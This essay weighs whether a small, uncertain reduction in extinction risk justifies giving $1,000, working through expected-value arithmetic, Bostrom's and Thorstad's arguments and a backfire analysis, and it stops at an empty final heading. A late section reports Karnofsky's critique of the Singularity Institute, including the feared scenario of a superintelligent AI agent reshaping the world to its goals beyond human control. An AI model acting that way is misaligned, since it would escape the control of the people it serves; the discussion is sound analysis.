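# Whether uncertain risk reduction can justify giving up a modest sum

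## The argument and what it answers

Some charities, research groups and government programmes try to make human extinction a little less likely. Suppose one of these charities asks a woman for $1,000. She would notice the loss but could easily bear it, and she agrees that extinction would be worse than any disaster in history. But she keeps the money because she suspects it would barely change the probability of extinction, and she can't rule out that the charity's work will make things worse.

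She refuses because she thinks the effect of such work is too small, or too uncertain in direction, to justify even a modest personal cost. Her argument answers the claim that so much depends on human survival that almost any improvement in the odds is worth $1,000. The dispute belongs partly to ethics and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and much of it depends on one short calculation.

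### The basic test

An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. An effort is any project, charity or policy that aims to lower such a risk.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a rescue team has a one in ten chance of saving fifty trapped miners, and otherwise saves nobody, sending it has an expected value of five lives, even though no outcome saves exactly five people. Sending a team that is certain to save three people elsewhere has an expected value of three lives. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) describes ranking options by expected value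 as the standard view in normative decision theory. On that view, if only one team can go, it should be the one that might save the miners.

The woman's $1,000 can matter in two ways. It may prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, with probability p₊, or it may backfire and cause one that would not otherwise have happened, with probability p₋. In all other cases humanity would survive either way or perish either way, so the gift makes no difference. The gift's efficacy is the net fall in the probability of catastrophe, p₊ − p₋.

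Let V stand for the stakes, the value lost if the catastrophe happens, and G for the good that the money would do otherwise. The basic test is then: give if

(p₊ − p₋) × V > G

Suppose the stakes are just the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive. With p₊ at two in a billion and p₋ at one in a billion, the efficacy is one in a billion and the gift is worth eight lives in expectation. Swap the two chances and the gift costs eight lives. The size of the effect, how large it is, stays the same under the swap, while its sign, whether it is good or bad, reverses. (The formula assumes that causing a catastrophe is as bad as averting one is good.)

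These chances are credences, degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, because there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate frequencies. Bostrom takes the relevant probability to be the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence, so a charity's p₊ can change when people learn more, even if the charity does nothing new.

G depends on what the woman would otherwise do with the $1,000. It is small if she would spend the money on a holiday, but larger if she would send it to a good health charity, which makes the test harder to pass. Someone trying to do as much good as possible has to compare the gift with the best other use of the money, even if she would have used it differently.

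### Bostrom's calculation

The case for giving starts from the claim that V is enormous. Bostrom argues for this under explicit simplifying assumptions: lives usually have significant positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. The last assumption requires counting future people. A reader who rejects it and counts only people alive today gets stakes of billions of lives.

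He begins with Earth alone. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people live on it at any one time, that makes 10^18 years of human life (a 1 followed by 18 zeros), or about 10^16 lives. Settling other star systems raises his lower bound to 10^34 years of biological human life. If future minds run mostly on computers instead of brains, he gets at least 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Other estimates start lower. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry expects at least 100 trillion (10^14) future lives, on the conservative assumption that humanity never leaves Earth.

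Bostrom then gives the largest of his figures, 10^52 lives, only a 1% chance of being correct. Even so, he writes, cutting existential risk by just one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is worth "a hundred billion times ...".

The sentence's figure appears to be too low by a factor of ten billion, given its premises. One per cent of 10^52 lives is 10^50 lives. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20, so the product is 10^30 lives. The stated figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20.

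In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, noticed the same gap. One wondered whether Bostrom had meant the old British billion, a million million. That wouldn't close the gap, because the cut in risk would become 10^-26 and the product 10^24 lives, while the figure in his sentence would become 10^26.

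Since the slip understates the result, correcting it strengthens Bostrom's case. Still, it is a little unsettling that a calculation can be off by a factor of ten billion without changing its conclusion, which depends almost entirely on the choice of V. The table below multiplies several estimates of the stakes by two cuts in risk that Bostrom uses, the one above and a much larger one of a millionth of a percentage point. It counts every hundred years as one life, as his figures imply.

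| Estimate of the stakes | Future lives | Lives gained from a cut of 10^-8 (a millionth of a percentage point) | Lives gained from a cut of 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth only | 10^14 | 1 million | 0.000001 |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10^16 | 100 million | 0.0001 |
| Bostrom, biological humans among the stars | 10^32 | 10^24 | 1 trillion |
| Bostrom, minds on computers, at a 1% chance | 10^50 | 10^42 | 10^30 |

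The larger reduction in risk is worth at least a million lives in every row. The smaller one is worth 10^30 lives or a millionth of one life, depending on which future is assumed. The famous sentence therefore holds only if the most expansive future is a real possibility, while the more modest claim holds even on the most cautious estimate.

Bostrom stipulated both reductions to show what a reduction of a given size would be worth, not to estimate what $1,000 buys. He is also more guarded than the sentence suggests when people quote it alone. He writes that one "might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction beats saving a billion lives for certain, and he concedes in a note that ethical theories which add up value in this way have unresolved problems with extremely small chances. For the test above, he has argued for a value of V but has not supplied the two probabilities.

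### How the objection took shape

Critics were attacking those two blanks before the 2013 paper. The first long dispute began in 2010 on the blog of GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well. It concerned the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that aimed to lower the risks from AI that far exceeds human abilities.

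Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007, wrote its *Singularity Summit* (2010) because readers kept asking what he thought of the institute. He accepted that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

In the comments, Paul Crowley argued for giving, suggesting that for anyone who values total utility, it is hard to see how a charity that helps people alive today could match one that achieves even a fairly small reduction in existential risk. Ian Turner replied that this holds only if one can be confident that the charity's work is effective, since its attempt to reduce the risk might instead bring about the end of life. Crowley answered that the expected change in risk only has to be downward and "non-negligible", so confidence isn't necessary.

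Crowley was right about expected value. A gift can pass the basic test even if its giver thinks it will very probably achieve nothing. Karnofsky agreed with him "if taken literally", then set two thresholds for "non-negligible". The expected effect on survival had to exceed that of everyday good works, which add to the resources and skills that humanity can draw on. It also had to be large enough that paying would not amount to giving in to Pascal's mugging, a case in which a huge claimed payoff seems to compel payment despite its tiny, ungrounded probability. He was not convinced that any direct proposal he had heard met both thresholds, and he later defended this position against Nick Beckstead in the same thread.

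Karnofsky accepted appeals to large stakes in principle, saying that cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of investment. He objected that the arguments were "non-contingent", meaning that they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the particular proposal or the people running it. This fairly describes the table above, which would look the same even if every charity in the field were incompetent.

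The argument continued on LessWrong in *Is GiveWell.org the best charity (excluding SIAI)*, a thread that seems to date from 2011. One commenter objected that high stakes are only a reason to give if one knows whether giving would help or harm. Karnofsky (2012) then published a long critique of the institute there, and the institute's staff replied.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met relied mainly on one argument. They held that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. By his account, the term "Pascal's mugging" came from the institute itself, which consistently opposed arguments of that type. The view he was answering was therefore much more popular among donors than at the institute.

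*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) describes his later move from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. He had assumed that the relevant experts had strong reasons for ignoring the problem, but he came to believe that no established field had the relevant expertise. He had also grown more hopeful about projects without quick feedback. These are reasons to revise an estimate of the risk, or of what people can do about it, and they don't depend on a larger V.

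### Four premises, three conclusions

Put in order, the objections make an argument with four premises:

1. The effect may be too small. Even if the charity does some good, p₊ − p₋ for a single gift may be minute.
2. The sign of the effect is unknown. The giver can't tell whether p₊ is larger than p₋.
3. The estimates that favour giving are unreliable. They come from guesswork about events without precedent.
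4. Enormous stakes cannot make up for these faults.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise, because without it a defender of giving can grant much of the rest and still multiply by 10^50. Whether the premise is true depends on which fault one has in mind. If the effect is known to be positive and its only fault is that it is small, large stakes make up for it on the basic test. Tarsney notes that, on Bostrom's figures, one should pass up enormous good in the present even for a probability of success around 10^-30. A critic who accepts the figures and still refuses has to stop ranking options by expected value, at least when the chances are very small.

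The case is different when the sign of the effect is unknown. If the giver's credences in success and in backfire are exactly equal, p₊ − p₋ is zero, and so is its product with V, however large V is. Premise 4 then follows by arithmetic. But exact equality is a strong condition, and if either credence is even slightly higher, the size of the product again scales with V.

An unreliable estimate should get less weight, but its unreliability alone isn't a reason to think the true figure is lower. A guess about something without precedent could also be too low.

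People also draw different conclusions from these premises, often without noticing which one they have reached. The weakest is that the woman may keep her $1,000. Tarsney gives this some support when he says that, intuitively, taking the long shot is not irrational, but nobody is rationally required to give up a high chance of doing significant good for a vanishingly small chance of doing an astronomical amount. However, he is comparing two ways of helping others. To justify spending the money on herself, the woman needs a further claim about how much she can be morally obliged to do.

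A stronger conclusion is that she has no reason at all to give to the charity. That would follow if her gift did no good or did harm, or if the evidence were so poor that no view about the gift's effect could guide her. It doesn't follow just because the expected benefit is small, since a small expected benefit is still a reason to give, even if other reasons outweigh it.

The remaining conclusion is that another use of the money is better. This can be true even if the gift does real and measurable good, since it requires only that G be larger, and Karnofsky's comparison with everyday good works points to this conclusion. It does not justify the woman in keeping the $1,000. If a health charity would do more with the money than the effort against extinction, the same test favours giving it to the charity.

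## How small an effect would repay a modest sum

Anyone who calls a gift's effect too small needs to say how large it would have to be. The break-even effect is the smallest net fall in the probability of catastrophe at which the gift does as much expected good as the best other use of the money. In the basic test, it equals G, the expected good from that other use, divided by the stakes V.

According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a page last updated in September 2025, saving a life costs about $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 through cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 through mosquito nets. At a round $5,000, the woman's $1,000 would save 0.2 lives in expectation. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the break-even effect is

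0.2 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 2.5 × 10^-11

or one in 40 billion. It would be 3.6 × 10^-11 at the cheapest of GiveWell's prices and 2.3 × 10^-11 at the dearest, so the choice of health charity hardly matters.

GiveWell (2017) warns that these prices rest on limited data, informed guesses and value judgements. But even if they were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the break-even effect would still be between 2.5 × 10^-12 and 2.5 × 10^-10. The calculation also treats all lives alike. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so counting years of life instead of lives would raise the break-even effect somewhat.

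One in 40 billion is easier to picture at the scale of a large budget. A billion dollars is a million gifts of $1,000. If every gift were equally effective, the billion would break even by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9975%. A 1% chance of lowering it by 0.25 percentage points would also be enough.

An impartial giver who accepts premise 1 must therefore believe that a billion dollars would achieve less than this. That may well be true of a particular charity, but it depends on how well the charity spends money, and the small effect of one gift doesn't show that it's true.

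### Giving for one's own sake

Suppose instead that the woman cares only about her own survival. US government agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). The figure describes how people trade money against small risks. Someone who values her life at $10 million would pay up to $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying. To break even, her gift has to lower her own risk of death by 10^-4, four million times the impartial break-even effect.

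No charity is likely to offer her a fall of 10^-4 in the risk of extinction for $1,000, because fifty such gifts would then take half a percentage point off that risk for $50,000. At the impartial break-even effect, her $1,000 buys extra safety worth a fortieth of a cent to her. So for a purely self-interested giver, the argument from small effects is about as strong as an argument about charity can be.

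It is strong because she pays the whole cost and gets one eight-billionth of the benefit. Her calculation changes if other people pay too. If everyone in a country of 300 million pays $1,000, each person gets the protection that $300 billion buys, and the whole sum has to lower the risk by 10^-4 to be worth it to each of them. That is about 3 × 10^-13 per $1,000, well below even the impartial donor's break-even effect, because the citizens give up only their own spending while the donor gives up a fifth of a child's life. Self-interest can therefore favour a tax even when it does not favour a private gift.

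Most moral views lie between pure self-interest and complete impartiality. A simple model of these views lets the woman count her own interests m times as heavily as a stranger's. Since $1,000 is worth a ten-thousandth of her life to her, she may keep it whenever the gift would save fewer than m/10,000 lives in expectation. A gift at the impartial break-even effect saves 0.2 lives in expectation, so she may refuse to give it only if m is more than 2,000.

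The health charity would also save 0.2 lives with her $1,000, so the same weight excuses her from giving to it. Her permission to keep the money then comes from a general view about how much she can be morally required to give up, not from doubt about the extinction charity's effect. That doubt matters only if the extinction charity does less good than the health charity, or if she has already decided to give and is choosing between them.

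This kind of permission is much harder to defend if future people count. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth, an effect of 2.5 × 10^-11 saves 250,000 lives in expectation, and to justify refusing, she would have to give her own interests 2.5 billion times the weight of a stranger's. Hardly anyone would defend a weight that large, though on some views morality limits how much it can demand of a person without using weights at all.

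### What published estimates imply

In a 2023 report, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, asked how existential-risk projects fare if nobody counts the distant future. To value preventing a catastrophe, she gave equal weight to everyone living over the next 120 to 180 years, assumed a population and quality of life close to today's, and left out animals and all later people. She then modelled twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each and compared them with the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets.

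Her best-known threshold is 1.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. A project that passes it does at least ten times as much good per dollar as the nets. The break-even effect, at which a project does as much good per dollar as the nets, is lower. Her results put it at roughly 0.15 to 0.2 basis points per billion dollars, or 1.5 to 2 × 10^-11 per $1,000. This is slightly below the figure worked out above, mainly because she also counts people who will be born over the period.

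Duffy's most cautious project has a 20% chance of making any difference, and a 55% chance that the difference, if there is one, is for the better. It yields about 13 healthy years of life per $1,000, against 19 for the nets. A second project, with both chances raised to 90%, yields 188. Duffy regards both projects as plausible, though she calls the second less conservative, so on her model a sensible person could accept or reject premise 1.

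She acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. Many inputs are her own judgements, and she assumes that every project lowers the risk on average, even though some may backfire. The report also cites Eli Lifland's estimate that work on existential and other global catastrophic risks saves a present life for between $125 and $1,250. Lifland based this on rough figures that people in the field commonly assume. If all those lives were saved by preventing extinction, $1,000 would lower the risk by between 10^-10 and 10^-9, or 4 to 40 times the break-even effect.

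Jones studies a different kind of giver. In his model a whole society decides how much to spend against extinction from AI, and its members care only about themselves. Each person splits an income between consumption and safety, everyone makes the same choice, and the risk either strikes or doesn't at the end of the decade. In the main case:

- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything
- no amount of spending can remove more than half of it
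- a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, bringing the total risk down from 1% to 0.75%

With these inputs, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. By his approximation, the best level in the main case also falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

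The 15.8% looks too high for the model's own inputs. Spending that share of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to someone who values her life at $10 million. The March 2025 version appears to count ten years of spending as one when comparing it with the value of a life. If all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent in the main case returns about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending anything would then make sense only if a year's GDP could remove about four-fifths of the removable risk instead of half.

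His simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. If a life is valued at $10 million, people would pay $100,000 each to remove a 1% risk of death, which comes to more than 5% of GDP a year if spread over two decades. But this is the most they would pay for complete success, and the calculation doesn't estimate what the money would achieve.

Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. In a country of 300 million people at $85,000 a head, a year's GDP is $25.5 trillion. At that average rate, the woman's $1,000 would reduce the risk by about 10^-13. This is 250 times less than the impartial break-even effect, so a donor who took this figure at face value and counted only people alive today should choose the health charity.

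She shouldn't take it at face value, because an average over trillions of dollars is a poor guide to what a small charity achieves with its next thousand. Early money in a neglected field may do much more per dollar. Even so, Duffy's plausible projects are about 150 to 7,000 times as effective per dollar as Jones's main case, and neither author measured the effect of any actual project. (Asteroid surveys are a partial exception, since astronomers can count what they have found.) If premise 1 is true, that is because real efforts fall near the bottom of this range.

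A much earlier argument relied on enormous stakes. *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks* (Recumbent, 2011), a post on a utilitarian discussion forum, used a spreadsheet to argue that even people of modest means should give to charity, with several existential risks among the best causes. Recumbent thought the analysis could support some conclusions as long as it was wrong by less than ten orders of magnitude, because he or she expected at least 10^30 future minds. If extrapolated blindly, the analysis also implied that humanity should spend more than its entire economy on these risks.

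### Dangerous centuries make the future worth less

Whether such stakes are credible depends partly on how long humanity can expect to last. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely this century have less reason to value preventing it than they suppose. He accepts expected value reasoning and gives future people full weight, so someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can't dismiss Thorstad's by rejecting its ethical assumptions.

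He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Let each century be worth v if humanity survives it, and let every century carry the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

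At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is 999.

Now let an effort remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century goes up by f × r. Getting through it brings v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which together make v/r. The gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

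Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also implies a shorter future to save. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing all of this century's risk is worth one extra century of human life.

In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad compared humanity to a patient offered a harsh treatment with a 50% chance of success. At 34 he would take it, because he might then live for decades. At 95 he might prefer to spend his remaining time in comfort, since he would soon face other dangers even if the treatment worked.

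The interview also brings out a problem with Bostrom's figures. He multiplies a risk reduction of a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) by 10^16 lives, which assumes that the reduction raises humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by the same amount. A billion years is ten million centuries, and for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving them all, the average risk per century has to be below about two in a million. A charity that makes this century slightly safer raises that chance by far less than 10^-8 unless later centuries are already extremely safe.

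Thorstad's result cuts the stakes drastically, but premise 1 still fails for an impartial giver. In the terms of the basic test, the gift's efficacy is f × r and the stakes are v/r. If v is a century of life for eight billion people, or eight billion lives by the measure used in the earlier tables, then a constant risk of 20% puts the stakes at 40 billion lives. The break-even effect is then 5 × 10^-12, a fifth of the figure for people alive today. The calculation for living people doesn't assume a vast future, so Thorstad's result doesn't change it.

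A constant risk could also be much lower than 20% a century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks a commonly used rate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. A tenth of that rate is about 1% a century, which would make the stakes a hundred centuries.

Thorstad tries several changes that might restore astronomical stakes while keeping the risk at 20%. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number, it is worth 4.5 centuries. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of one century.

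### Whether the danger will pass

Supposing that the danger is temporary is the only change that helps much. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity has technology powerful enough to destroy itself and hasn't learned to control it, but if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, reducing the risk now would make a long, safe future more likely.

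The table compares how large an effect $1,000 must have to break even under different assumptions. All the comparisons assume that the money could otherwise save 0.2 lives and that a century is worth eight billion lives.

| Who counts, and how risk behaves | Lives at stake | Break-even effect of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 × 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^-11 |
| Future people too, risk always 20% a century | 4 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^-12 |
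| Future people too, risk always 1% a century | 8 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^-13 |
| Future people too, 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 6.4 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^-14 |
| Newberry's estimate, Earth only | 10^14 | 2 × 10^-15 |

The dangerous period has to be short. If the 20% risk lasted for fifty centuries before falling to 0.1%, humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach the safe period, and the stakes would fall back to 40 billion lives.

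Thorstad doubts the hypothesis because its supporters usually blame technology for the present danger and expect technology to keep advancing, so they have to explain why the risk will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low. He considers three explanations and finds them inadequate.

One reason to expect the risk to fall is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by uniting. But a country with 5% of the world's population already has a 5% stake in the world's survival, so a single world government would have at most twenty times as much reason to act. A second reason comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend enough on safety to bring the risk down. In that model consumption drives the risk, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame technology. The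 result also requires societies to spend close to the best amount on safety, which they don't do now. A third reason is that settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in ten thousand, so nearly all of his total of one in six comes from human activity, and Thorstad sees no reason to expect people on Mars to be safe from an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

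These are good reasons to doubt that the danger will pass soon, but they don't address the argument that many supporters consider the best. Advanced AI might itself end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that could manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this aside as too large a question for one paper.

The hypothesis can also greatly raise the expected value of reducing risk even if it is unlikely. Suppose the woman gives 1% credence to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of only 0.01% a century, and 99% to a constant risk of 20% a century. Cutting this century's risk is then worth about 17 times as much as it would be if she were certain of the constant 20%. The stakes stay low only if her credence in the hypothesis is well below 1%, and the weaknesses Thorstad finds in three arguments for it don't obviously justify a credence that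 low.

In the interview, he answers that defenders of astronomical stakes respond this way to each objection separately. They grant that population forecasters are probably right that humanity won't fill all the available space, and lower their estimate by eight orders of magnitude. Then they grant that the danger probably won't pass, and lower it by nine more. Their case could survive either concession alone, but he doubts it could survive all of them together. Seventeen orders of magnitude would reduce Bostrom's 10^16 lives to a tenth of one life.

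Concessions of this kind can remove the value of the distant future from the calculation, but not the value of protecting the eight billion people now alive. Thorstad allows that the benefits to living people alone may make some efforts cost-effective, and says that his argument does little to challenge those efforts. For them, the woman's $1,000 still has to lower the risk by only one part in 40 billion, though it may not lower the risk at all.

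## Whether an effort does good or harm

If the charity's work raises the risk of extinction, the woman's $1,000 does worse than nothing, and large stakes make the damage larger.

She might fear this because a project can make a catastrophe more likely despite its founders' intentions. She might also accept that the charity makes extinction less likely but wonder whether the future it protects will be good. LessWrong users argued about whether projects could backfire years before philosophers modeled the second worry.

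### The Nuclear Threat Initiative

The LessWrong argument, in the GiveWell thread mentioned in the opening section, was about the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity endorsed by Warren Buffett that tries to reduce the danger of nuclear war. One commenter doubted that anybody could tell whether a gift to it would make such a war less likely, arguing that even the best foreign policy experts have been poor at predicting the side effects of policies. If a country cuts its arsenal, a rival might come to believe that a first strike could succeed. A campaign against nuclear weapons might also discourage nuclear power and so worsen global warming. By contrast, a donor to a well-studied vaccination programme can be reasonably sure that she isn't spreading the disease.

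Another commenter suspected a bias, since people like to know that they have succeeded and dislike ambiguous odds. The commenter argued that ambiguity reduces the value of a gift by far fewer orders of magnitude than the stakes add. The sceptic answered that those orders of magnitude matter only if one knows whether the gift does good or harm, which is correct on the basic test.

However, a donor can be unsure whether an effort does good or harm and still think one is more likely. A defender of giving offered an example in which an effort has a 0.2% chance of averting extinction. If it also has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the net effect is 0.1%, and the effort keeps half its value. If the chance of causing it is 0.198%, the net effect is 0.002%, and the effort keeps a hundredth of its value, which is still enormous with stakes like Bostrom's.

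One participant questioned the assumption in this arithmetic that the benefit and the harm are equal in size. That assumption seems a fair starting point, because averting a catastrophe preserves the same uncertain future that causing one would destroy.

How much backfire the woman can tolerate depends on how effective her gift is when it works. The table counts only the eight billion people now alive and compares two gifts of $1,000. One has a 10^-9 chance of success, the most optimistic estimate in the previous section. The other has a 5 × 10^-11 chance, which is twice the break-even effect.

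| Chance of backfire, as a share of the chance of success | Expected lives saved if p₊ is 10^-9 | Expected lives saved if p₊ is 5 × 10^-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 97.5% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 125% | −2 | −0.1 |

A gift has to save 0.2 lives to match the health charity. The more effective gift does so even if it is almost as likely to backfire as to succeed, but the less effective one falls short if it is more than half as likely to backfire as to succeed. Premises 1 and 2 support each other, because an effort that does little good when it works can match the charity only if its risk of harm is low.

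### Whether the two chances could balance

The defender argued that the chances of success and backfire are very unlikely to cancel out. For the risk of backfire to cut the Initiative's value by 99%, the Initiative would have to be 99% as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, which the defender found hard to believe. If a critic thinks backfire is more likely than success, then stopping the Initiative would reduce existential risk, and a donor might do well to fund that instead.

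On this view, the woman has a reason to spend her $1,000 on one side or the other unless the two chances are almost equal. For the more effective gift in the table, backfire would have to be between 97.5% and 102.5% as likely as success. (This assumes that $1,000 of opposition can cancel $1,000 of work, which is generous to opposition.)

The sceptic agreed that the range is narrow in reality but denied that people can tell which side of it they are on. If forced to bet on whether the Initiative makes nuclear war less likely, the sceptic would take either side at even odds, and would expect to do no better than chance on a hundred such questions. The sceptic argued that evidence must exist but nobody knows how to separate it from noise, and that people who care deeply about a question tend to find meaning in noise. The sceptic admitted that this tendency might also explain the sceptic's own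 view.

The defenders replied that a probability describes what a person knows, so someone who knows very little can still have one. If the woman learns that her estimates are usually too high or too low, she should correct them. And if she had to offer odds on thousands of such claims, without knowing which side of each bet she would have to take, she would need to choose a probability for each.

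The numbers can support either side. Suppose the woman is sure that her gift will change the risk by 10^-9 and doubts only the direction. She needs to be only 51.25% confident that the change is an improvement. Subtracting the 48.75% chance of harm from that leaves 2.5% of eight lives, or 0.2. It would be surprising if everything she knew about a charity left her closer to 50% than that.

But she could never show that her judgment is that good. A tester would need her answers to about 6,400 similar questions, along with the correct ones, to tell someone who is right 51.25% of the time from someone who is guessing. Whether she should act on such a slight lean depends partly on whether she must have a single exact credence, which some philosophers deny.

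### A well-meant programme that did harm

In some fields researchers can measure whether a programme backfires. American programmes known as Scared Straight took teenagers who were in trouble, or seemed to be heading for it, to visit prisons. The organisers hoped that a frightening look at prison life would deter them from crime.

Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine trials of prison-visit programmes for teenagers in *"Scared Straight" and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2013). The trials ran in the United States between 1967 and 1992 and involved nearly 1,000 young people, almost all male. Each used random or nearly random assignment to compare teenagers who visited a prison with similar teenagers who did not. When the reviewers combined the seven trials with usable figures, the odds of later offending were about 1.7 times as high among the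 visitors. If 30% of the other group offended, for example, about 42% of the visitors would.

The result shows that a plausible and well-meant programme can have the opposite of its intended effect, though one case doesn't show that this is common. Researchers found the harm by comparing groups that differed only in whether they had made the visit. Nobody can do the same for an effort against extinction, because there is only one world and extinction can happen only once. A donor has to rely on the reasoning behind the effort and any intermediate results she can check.

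### Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute

The sceptic in the LessWrong thread made an exception for the Singularity Institute, arguing that it was unlikely to make things worse because other people were going to build advanced AI anyway, probably with less care. In his long 2012 critique, Karnofsky concluded instead that the institute's work was more likely to do harm than good.

The institute feared that someone would build an AI far more intelligent than humans, that the AI would reshape the world to suit its goals, and that nobody could stop it. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance how to give an AI goals that fit what humans want. It called the product of this work Friendliness theory.

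Karnofsky imagined a case in which the institute succeeded by its own standards. Its researchers had a formal argument that their AI's goals were safe, a hundred of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience had checked the argument, and the researchers switched the AI on. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because he thought complex plans usually fail when people can't test them along the way. The goals might contain an unforeseen flaw, or the AI might have a mistaken picture of the world, and by the institute's own reasoning even a small error would probably be catastrophic.

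Karnofsky also thought that the institute was ignoring a safer kind of software, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent works out the best action and then carries it out. He argued that a highly intelligent tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and that it could help people test an agent's goals before they released it. In his view, the institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, and so encouraged people to build the more dangerous kind.

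He concluded that the institute's work would increase the risk of extinction if it affected that risk at all. He thought it far more likely that the work would have no effect, because future AI would probably look nothing like the institute's picture of it. In terms of the basic test, he thought that p₊ and p₋ were both small and that p₋ was larger. He did not consider his argument rigorous, and said that the institute's arguments were too vague to refute properly.

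Karnofsky also thought that donors could help the institute's mission by withholding money, because the incentive alone would do more good than a donation. The institute had published no clear answer to his objections, and he considered its record poor. In 2009, for instance, it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money into a fund for that purpose and make grants from it later. He didn't want the institute to lose all its funding, and thought the case for giving it some money was stronger than for giving it as much as it had. His advice would therefore justify the woman in refusing this charity, but not in spending the $1,000 on herself.

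Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, generally agreed in comments on a draft that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. In a later reply, he denied that the institute meant to pursue one approach blindly, and said a specialist team would also learn which kinds of research were likely to stay useful as AI developed. He doubted that governments could enforce a ban on dangerous AI research, because such research needs only a few computers and the rewards for success are huge.

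Much of this dispute depends on what other people would do. If somebody is going to build a powerful agent whatever the institute does, a theory that makes agents a little safer reduces the risk, even if tools would be safer still. If the institute persuades people to build agents who would otherwise have built tools, it increases the risk. Karnofsky had considered a possible race to build agents, and replied that a programmer reckless enough to release one to gain power would be unlikely to slow down and apply Friendliness theory, so security measures against such people would make more sense.

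Karnofsky's later change of mind, described in the opening section, was not a simple reversal. In 2012 he already considered reducing catastrophic risks a promising cause, and his verdict on whether the work did good or harm concerned one organisation. But much of his critique rested on a distrust of projects without quick feedback, which had eased by 2016. The fact that a careful judge changed a central assumption within four years gives the sceptic some support, though he changed it for reasons rather than at random.

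### When survival looks like a bad bet

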